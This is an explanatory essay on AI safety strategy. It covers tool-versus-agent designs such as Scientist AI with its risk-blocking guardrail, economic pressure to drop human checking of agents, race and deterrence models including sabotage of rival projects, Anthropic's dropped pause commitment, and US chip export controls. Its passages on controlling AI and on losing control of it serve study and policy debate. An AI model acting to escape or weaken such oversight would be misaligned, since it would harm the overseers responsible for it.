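A company can offer a general range of services without building a single general system. Drexler (2019) called this model Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Many systems would each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new ones by interpreting a client's request, suggesting a design, building it and testing it. Together, they could eventually do anything an AGI could, because they could develop any missing service.

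Translation shows how a system can have broad knowledge and still do only one thing. Knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry improves its translations, but its job is still to turn one text into another and stop. More knowledge doesn't give it other goals. So Drexler could accept that skills transfer between tasks and still deny that this leads to an agent with wide-ranging goals.

His design has no AGI agent that keeps rewriting itself. He considers the incentives to build such an agent "remarkably small", so he doesn't propose a ban. AI could still speed up AI research, but through a network of development services rather than inside one machine.

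But buyers may want the agent anyway. Drexler accepts that people will want systems that plan and act in the world. Someone might, for example, want an agent that looks for ways to make money and pursues them with almost no supervision. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post by a reader who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, treats the ideas as important but questions many of the conclusions. AI products have since only partly fit Drexler's model. Companies sell AI as services, but many run on the same few general models.

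### Tool AI

Aguirre wants governments to make the choice that Drexler expected developers to make themselves. He describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers a system most dangerous when all three are high. He calls systems "Tool AI" if they lack at least one of these properties or if people can reliably control them. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, AlphaGo is highly intelligent but plays only Go, and a personal assistant could be general and autonomous as long as its abilities were modest. He compares risky tools to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

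His plan would forbid full AGI and superintelligence until people know how to control them. Besides limits on computing power, it relies mainly on strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if nobody can prove they were careless. The rule would apply to systems that combine all three properties. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or safely controllable. In the invented example, expected damages of more than $30 million would make the ten specialised models cheaper than the general one.

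Aguirre argues that we could get almost everything we want from AI this way. Biologists and chemists with good tools could still speed up medicine, though he admits that some cures would take longer. That is a serious drawback, and its size depends on how much an AGI would add to what experts could do with tools.

The three properties may also be hard to separate, and Aguirre concedes that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He put the chance of reaching human-level agency by combining known techniques at 90%, since a programmer can already turn a language model into an agent by adding software around it. A developer could therefore sell a passive model that met the rules, and a customer could turn it into an agent. Aguirre suggests training models to plan only a short way ahead, or to avoid questions about what to do. Either restriction would make the model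 less useful to the people most willing to pay for it.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could match an AGI's knowledge but have no goals. In this "Scientist AI", a world model generates theories that could explain the available data. An inference machine then uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability.

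Several features of the design should stop it from becoming an agent. Its training objective doesn't depend on what happens in the world after it answers, so training never rewards it for influencing events. Its operators can also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist. This matters for events such as elections, where a forecast could change the result. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer as it gets more computing power, because more computing brings it closer to the single best solution to its training problem.

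They propose using it to help scientists, support safer AI research and act as a guardrail for agents. The guardrail would estimate the chance that an action would cause harm and block it if the risk was too high. For example, if the operator accepted a risk of one in a thousand and the system estimated one in fifty, the agent could not proceed. Bengio and colleagues would prefer that companies not build general agents with superhuman abilities at all, but they propose the guardrail in case some do.

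LawZero, a non-profit whose scientific work Bengio directs, describes a newer version of the design in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The training method teaches the system to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can learn from what people write without adopting their goals and biases. LawZero's researchers also give a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

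The approach has not yet been tested at large scale. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip designer Nvidia is donating computing power, which will help LawZero train and evaluate core parts of the system. LawZero has raised a little over $35 million, about 0.35% of the $10 billion Microsoft invested in OpenAI. If Scientist AI falls behind general agents, this funding gap will make it hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to its design.

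### Why tools tend to become agents

An agent can be more useful than a tool, which is a problem for all three proposals. The writer Gwern Branwen set out this problem in a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". A tool that recommends share trades has to wait for a person to approve each one, and by then a rival's agent may already have bought the shares. An agent can also choose which information to gather and which experiments to run, so it may learn more than a tool that waits for instructions.

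Drexler's reply is reasonable for some decisions. He accepts that businesses and armies will hand over tactical choices when speed matters. For strategic choices, such as whether a company should enter a new market, the stakes are higher and a few days' delay seldom matters, so the people in charge can compare the advice with other advice and decide for themselves.

Catalini and colleagues are less optimistic because checking takes time. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time, so some tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A company may then profit from using agents without checking their work, because it keeps the gains while others bear part of the risk. Automation can also reduce the number of people able to check the work, because junior employees lose the routine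 tasks that would have made them experts. The model is theoretical, but it explains how companies could drop human oversight even if every manager valued it.

LawZero's own plans also suggest that a tool which only answers questions isn't enough. The organisation is researching agentic extensions of Scientist AI, in which separate, auditable code carries out actions such as searches and a guardrail withholds risky answers. The predictor itself would still have no goals, but the complete system would act, and LawZero's safety argument doesn't yet cover that system.

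### The incentive to replace workers

In a 2022 essay, "The Turing Trap", the economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the related argument that researchers, businesses and governments all had too much incentive to build machines that imitate people and too little to build machines that extend what people can do. Workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power to the owners of the machines. If most workers are in that position, they may also lose the political power they would need to change it, which is why he called it a trap.

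Brynjolfsson asked readers to imagine that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, including herding sheep and making pottery. Greeks would have had far more free time, but no vaccines or engines. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from things nobody could do before. The comparison doesn't fit general AI perfectly, because general AI might also invent new things, but it weakens the case that copying existing jobs is the best use of a technology.

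In "The Wrong Kind of AI?" (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation takes tasks away from workers but also raises productivity, which can increase demand for labour in the tasks people still do. New technology can also create new tasks. Workers fare worst with what the economists call "so-so" technologies, such as automated telephone lines, which replace people without being much better or cheaper.

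The tax system can encourage such technologies. In a 2020 study with Andrea Manera, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%, but software and equipment at about 5%. Suppose a worker can do a job for $100 and a machine can do it for $110. With a labour tax of 28% and a machine tax of 5%, the worker costs the employer $128 and the machine $115.50, so the employer chooses the machine, although the worker would have used fewer resources.

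Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson both recommend taxing labour and capital more evenly. Acemoglu has also called for public funding of research into AI that complements workers, and for giving workers a say in how employers introduce it. Catalini and colleagues add that companies should be liable for the harm their unchecked agents cause, and that governments should pay for shared systems to verify AI's work. More even taxes would affect which AI products American employers buy, but would have less effect on a developer that sells worldwide.

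Other economists question whether replacing workers and assisting them are opposites. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb point out that satellite navigation automated a skill that London taxi drivers spent years learning, which also allowed many people without that skill to earn a living as drivers.

Narrow AI isn't necessarily better for workers either. Acemoglu and Restrepo's best-known evidence of harm concerns industrial robots, which are narrow machines. They estimated that, in the United States between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. General AI could leave fewer other jobs for people whose work has disappeared. Aguirre cites modelling by Anton Korinek and colleagues in which wages rise as machines take over parts of jobs, then collapse once machines can do nearly all of them. If that is right, the case for building narrow tools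 instead of general systems is strongest when machines are close to replacing workers fully, and much weaker before then.

### AlphaFold and the weather

AlphaFold is the best evidence that a narrow system can do outstanding work. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest where teams predict protein shapes before the organisers reveal the laboratory results. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

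Predicting protein structures suited a specialised model unusually well. AlphaFold could learn from about 170,000 structures that scientists had spent decades collecting in a public database, and scientists had a clear way to score each prediction. Few office jobs offer either, which helps to explain why companies haven't built a similar specialised model for managing a sales team.

Weather forecasting has the same advantages, and it tests a specialised system every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation, put its AI forecasting system into routine use in February 2025. The centre reported that the system beat its physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20%, while using about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. The centre still relies on the physics-based model to estimate the current weather, from which each forecast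 starts. A general model can explain a forecast or write code to analyse it, but this gives the centre no reason to replace a program that uses little energy and runs several times a day.

Narrow systems can still compete with general ones in 2026 where the data are good, the answers are easy to score and the same task comes up often, but they have more trouble attracting investment. Scientists can use the AlphaFold database for free, so most of its value goes to them rather than to Google. Google's sister company Isomorphic Labs has signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth nearly $3 billion, but those companies are paying for possible drugs rather than protein structures.

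General systems are also moving into scientific work. Genewein and colleagues mention groups of AI agents that propose new uses for existing drugs and compare one another's hypotheses. Such agents can run AlphaFold when they need a protein structure, so they don't have to predict structures as well as it does. A drug company might pay the developer of the general model for the whole project, even if the narrow model did the hardest step.

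## How rivalry between states affects speed and caution

A government may want powerful AI because it fears a rival state will build it first. Milner and Solstad's results suggest that such rivalry makes countries adopt technology faster. Rivalry may also make developers less careful, which matters more for AI, which could cause a worldwide disaster, than it did for railways or telephones.

### What makes competition a race

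According to *AI race*, a short EA Forum reference entry, competition becomes a race only when the prize for being first is large enough to make competitors want to relax their safety precautions. Two carmakers can compete for decades without such a race, because the one that launches a new kind of car second can still sell it.

An arms race has no set end point. Each state adds weapons to keep pace with the other, and this can go on for decades without a winner. It also does not have to involve carelessness, since a state can build many missiles and still guard them well.

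A security dilemma can start an arms race even between states that only want to be safe. When one state takes steps to protect itself, another can't tell whether they are defensive, so it assumes the worst and responds in kind. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection published by the research organisation RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that AI intensifies the dilemma because outsiders can count missiles but can't easily see progress in data, code and private computing clusters. A program that finds flaws in a state's own networks could also find them in its neighbour's.

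A security dilemma over AI becomes a race for superintelligence only if states believe that whoever builds it first will gain a large advantage.

### A model of corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of such a race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

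A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and its success is worth 1 − e to the runner-up. The leader can raise its safety until these are equal:

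s − D = s(1 − e), so s = D/e

If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would cut more corners and overtake it. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader's level is min(1, D/e), and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that. For a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity e | Leader's safety | Runner-up's payoff from overtaking | Runner-up's payoff from letting the leader win | Chance of disaster |
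|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, with the lead written as Δ. Their formula for the average risk of disaster, 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), is consistent with that rule. With two teams (n = 2) and μ and e both equal to 1, the average lead is 1/3, so the leader's average safety is 1/3 and the average chance of disaster is 2/3, which matches the formula.

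The model also covers teams that know less. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). In both cases, s has a maximum of 1.

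The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The top row shows that information can increase the danger, which is the paper's most surprising result. A team that knows its rival is close behind also knows that being careful could lose it the race. Knowing no team's capability is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own or knowing everyone's, but when μ and e are low, knowing everyone's can be safer than knowing only one's own.

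Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. So does a higher μ, because skill then matters more relative to corner-cutting. Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when μ is high and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that less safety always means more speed, that every team agrees about the danger, and that teams can't change their choices in response to one another. It still shows that a race can produce a disaster even when every team would prefer a safe AI, and that the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead.

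### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between two states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. Many people instead describe a race between two states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

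The trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma can differ in a single number. The tables show one state's payoffs, and the other state's are the same with the roles reversed. The trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's illustrative figures, and the 12 in the prisoner's dilemma is invented.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 12 | 1 |

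| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, a state does better by racing if its rival races, because its payoff is 1 instead of 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, it also does better by racing if its rival holds back, so mutual restraint collapses. In the trust dilemma, a state that races against a restrained rival gets only 2, less than it gets from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it, though mutual racing is stable too.

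The disagreement is therefore about what a state gains by winning alone. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why it may gain little. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack before the project is finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it if that state lost control of it. And the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government, which undermines the aim of protecting democracy.

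In a trust dilemma, restraint can also be the better choice even when a state doubts that its rival will hold back. If the state puts the probability of the rival holding back at p, then with the payoffs above, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is therefore better when p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that imperfect inspections could be enough to sustain a treaty.

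Arms control inspections can reveal military secrets as well as violations. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identify this as the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman accept that this problem probably rules out arms control for AI in general, which has both civilian and military uses throughout society. They are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need huge, visible data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. They concede that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites could make such a project harder to recognise.

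The argument assumes, as the racers do, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and understand this. One of its examples shows how racing can still seem sensible. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad. Building is then the safer choice, unless an agreement can reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%.

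### When restraint serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, examines when a state would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. In its model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each decide whether to race or pause. If the winner has raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure the researchers chose after reviewing surveys of AI experts. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than a rival's victory.

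They find four possible "worlds":

| World | Frontrunner | Laggard | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both consider a catastrophe extremely costly |
| Trust | Pauses if the laggard does | Pauses if the frontrunner does | Both prefer a mutual pause but fear the other will race |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The frontrunner has a good lead, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
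| Preemption | Races | Races | The states are nearly level and fear losing more than a catastrophe |

A simplified calculation shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be for the laggard to do better by pausing. Let a safe win be worth 1, a safe win by the rival 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. Suppose the laggard is certain to overtake a frontrunner that pauses. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C to the laggard, and pausing is worth 1 − W. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), the laggard should pause only if C is above about 5.7. If the loser still gets some of the benefits (W = 0.7), the threshold falls to about 3.7. Sharing the benefits of AI more widely could therefore make a moratorium easier to reach.

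Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited at present, though they see signs that people are becoming more worried about losing control. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an accessible summary of the work from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions hold today as a separate question. The result also assumes that leaders care about the true size of C, but a leader who doubts that AI could escape human control will act as if C were small.

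Concern about catastrophe may have no effect once a race has begun. In the example above, suppose the rival is already racing and will win unless the other state races too. Pausing is now worth 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C, because the rival's AI might also cause a catastrophe. Racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. The 0.15C term is the same in both, so the state should race however bad a catastrophe would be, provided that winning is worth anything.

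Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models competitors choosing when to deploy AGI. The "suicide region" is Tan's term for the conditions under which they deploy despite an expected loss. A worse potential disaster makes the region larger, because it lowers the value of deploying without making anyone wait. For the same reason, Tan expects smaller disasters would not stop the race.

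The result depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that each side treats the other's acceleration as given. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, states have not yet started to race, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Both results can be correct, and together they suggest that agreements are easier to reach before states commit to racing.

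Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause, or sharing the prize for winning the race. Liability gives developers a reason for caution, because whoever deploys unsafely then pays more than the others. It would be hard to use against states, since no court could reliably collect damages from a superpower, and nobody could collect them after human extinction. Prize-sharing seems more practical between governments, although a winner might break its promise to share.

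In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance their capabilities and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, constant racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its own plan alone) and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or "pace", slowing down to let safety research catch up, depending partly on their expectations. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not.

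Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is constant, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year if both race, and safety research advances at half the top speed. Racing then adds 5 percentage points a year to profit growth compared with pacing, which means keeping to the speed of safety research. Pacing is worth more to both firms if the risk of disaster is above 5% a year. Faster progress in safety research reduces the profit growth lost by pacing because the firms have to slow down less.

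Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about information. They find that restraint becomes harder if firms hide new capabilities before deploying them, because one firm can build a large lead before the other notices. In the older model, teams choose only once, so they cannot respond if a rival cheats, however much they know about it. Real developers adjust their plans over years, so the newer result is a better guide to whether they should share information. It assumes that firms are patient and correctly judge the risk to their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China, but they did not build the model for states.

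### How much winning would be worth

If the first state to build superintelligence gained only a modest advantage, states would have little reason to race for it or to attack a rival's project. Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead would be decisive only if military power jumped suddenly, before others could catch up, and the new system defeated nuclear deterrence.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. He argues that a state planning to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons could never fully rehearse the attack. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep systems off networks or find other ways to deliver them. Even with a much stronger economy and army, a state could not safely invade a nuclear power. Fearon worries more that AGI would let small groups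 make weapons of mass destruction.

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero and argues that companies and defence contractors profit from exaggerated claims about it. His forecast looks overconfident given how quickly AI has improved at mathematics and software. He argues more persuasively that armed forces can automate sensing and shooting, but people still have to decide which goals are worth fighting for.

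Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. A government might start a conflict by attacking a rival's project that it wrongly believes could give the rival a decisive advantage.

### How a state can signal restraint

The leading state could prevent such an attack by convincing its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. A promise requires no sacrifice, so an aggressive government would make it too. Rivals have more reason to believe a signal that would require a large sacrifice from an aggressive government.

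A president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. Political scientists call this "tying hands". Patell and Guest doubt it would be enough by itself, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

If AI greatly increases a state's power, a government that is restrained today may behave differently once it no longer has to fear retaliation. Its leaders may also change, or change their minds. Patell and Guest therefore consider "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that would make it harder for a state to attack its rivals. They also discuss writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, and using hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities.

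The most reliable ways to signal restraint may depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. But rivals are probably unsure whether AI can produce a decisive advantage or whether the United States will get one. If so, signals could still help, because the United States would only have to make an attack seem less worthwhile. Patell and Guest think restraint would be very hard to prove if rivals were certain that the United States would soon gain overwhelming power.

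### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats instead of reassurance in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument runs as follows:

1. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control.
2. If it keeps control, it can endanger its rivals. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
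3. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, for example with a cyberattack or, in an extreme case, a strike on its data centres.
4. Each state expects this response and so does not attempt to dominate the others.

The argument for deterrence by sabotage requires that states can notice a dangerous AI project in time, damage it, and keep the damage from starting a war. In nuclear deterrence, a state promises to retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists, so leaders must act on a forecast.

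Bids for superintelligence are hard to detect because, as Korzekwa noted about enforcing a ban, data centres with different purposes can look much alike. Suppose 50 of 1,000 large projects are such bids, and spies correctly identify 90% of them but also wrongly flag 10% of the ordinary projects. The spies would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so a state that sabotaged every flagged project would be wrong about two times in three.

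Better intelligence would prevent some mistakes, and a state could investigate before acting. But investigating takes time, and a state that believes its rival is weeks from success may not wait.

Escalation is the more serious objection. Katzke and Futerman think a state might gamble that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. Having non-nuclear options could make this more likely, because an attack that seems containable is easier to order. Mueller adds that covert sabotage is hard to trace. A government that can't prove who attacked it may be unable to threaten retaliation credibly, or may retaliate against the wrong country.

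In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that superpowers would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they believed their survival was at stake. They conclude that governments should look for ways to make those threats more stable. Their argument is a good reason to prepare for sabotage but a weaker reason to depend on it, because a likely threat can still be dangerous. Researchers also disagree about how likely such conflict is. Patell and Guest place the original argument at the high end of estimates of preventive conflict and other researchers' work at the low end.

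### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps argues that rapid development could make relations between great powers more stable. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states know something important is coming but can't judge one another's capabilities. A faster transition would shorten this period, which she compares to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AGI could also help leaders avoid mistakes by simulating how a rival might respond to sanctions or a blockade.

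Her argument assumes that governments can observe one another's progress, for example through published tests and measurements of computing power. She admits that states face a prisoner's dilemma over openness, because a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so even her faster path may leave more time to prepare than readers would expect from its name.

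Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that the speed of competition is itself dangerous. He expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He warns that at that pace, governments may not have time to build diplomatic channels and shared rules like those that eventually made nuclear rivalry more stable. Automated weapons could also respond to one another so quickly that people have no time to stop an escalation.

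Brundage cites evidence that companies already cut corners. They sometimes used to hold back a finished model for months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. He says better testing methods explain part of the change, but companies have also released products with faults they could have found. This evidence concerns commercial competition, so it supports the idea that speed reduces caution more directly than it supports his predictions about war.

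Kreps is right that uncertainty can be dangerous, but an opaque race would keep much of it and leave less time to correct mistakes. A state that wanted the stabilising effect she describes would have to arrange for openness before speeding up, and Brundage's proposals for shared safety standards and inspections would help. If leaders believe that secrecy protects their lead, acceleration is more likely to produce the race Brundage describes.

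### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In February 2026, partly because of competition, Claude developer Anthropic gave up a commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. The commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, came from a 2023 policy that linked more capable models to stricter safeguards.

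Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment when it took effect on 24 February. It has an appendix on competitors, and if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over them, it no longer promises to pause. The change closely fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader chooses full safety only when D is at least as large as e.

Anthropic's explanation also matches the theory. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that pausing alone would let less responsible developers take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". These statements don't prove Anthropic's motive, though. The company also replaced a simple trigger for pausing with more flexible responses, and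 its customers and investors give it ordinary commercial reasons to avoid a pause.

The old promise was also weaker than it appeared. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, notes that earlier versions already included a warning that Anthropic might revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In 2025, Brundage had noticed comparable exceptions in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The February change therefore made an existing exception much more prominent.

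In September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. A company that refuses to pause alone but favours a joint slowdown may be in a trust dilemma, where each company would slow down if it expected the others to. But it could also be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather keep going whatever the others do, and favour a joint slowdown because it expects someone to enforce the agreement. The US government could enforce a slowdown among American companies, but no higher authority could make both the United States and China slow down.

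## How the United States and China compete over chips and AI

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls (legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad) to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China. It can't order Chinese companies to train smaller models, so it restricts their access to the chips that large models require. The controls are probably the most ambitious attempt by one state to change another's path to general AI.

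### How an export control is meant to work

The policy depends on a chain of four steps:

1. The US government refuses to license sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers.
2. Chinese developers then have fewer chips, or slower ones, and so less compute.
3. With less compute, they train smaller models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers.
4. Their models are weaker than American ones, or reach the same level later.

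Refusing sales is practical because so few companies can make these chips. Nvidia and other American firms design most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. US law also covers many chips made abroad, because the factories use American technology.

The growth of effective compute, about 11.25 times a year on the figures of Genewein and colleagues, allows a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose that China has a tenth of America's effective compute and that both countries' totals grow at that rate. China reaches today's American level after t years, where

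11.25^t = 10, so t ≈ 0.95

That is about eleven months. A fivefold shortage would cause a delay of about eight months. Even a severe shortage delays the restricted country less than one might expect, as long as its own supply keeps growing.

If the controls also slow that growth, the delay gets longer every year. For example, if American hardware grows 3.75 times a year, Chinese hardware only doubles, and algorithms improve threefold in both countries, China's effective compute grows sixfold a year and its lag increases by about three months a year. This calculation assumes that only effective compute matters, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

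### Ways around the controls

A smuggler can order chips through a company in a third country and send them on to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China this way in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. This wide range makes it hard to tell whether smuggling was a minor or major source of chips.

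Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting capacity in data centres outside China, including in South-East Asia, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He said Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and attributed a lot of the new capacity to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

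Making its own chips is a slower way for China to overcome US export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of those controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Quality was also a problem. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's for training after repeated technical failures.

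Developers can also learn to train capable models with less compute. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of chip time and cost about $5.6 million. Meta used about eleven times as many hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released the same year. DeepSeek's figures exclude earlier research and failed experiments, but the saving on the final run was still large. Some Chinese developers may also have saved compute by distilling American models.

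### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, imposed new ones in October 2022. Their stated purpose was to restrict China's ability to produce advanced military systems, make faster military decisions and commit human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's legal summary *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022).

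Those rules judged a chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market, including the H800, which kept the computing power of its best product but had slower links. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and began to judge chips by performance density, or computing power relative to chip area. It also extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries to catch shipments through intermediaries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November, about a year after Nvidia started selling such chips.

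In December 2024, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's own chip industry. RCR Wireless' *US further limits China's chip advancements* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data fast enough that they don't sit idle. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to limit China's ability to "indigenize" advanced technologies that threatened American security.

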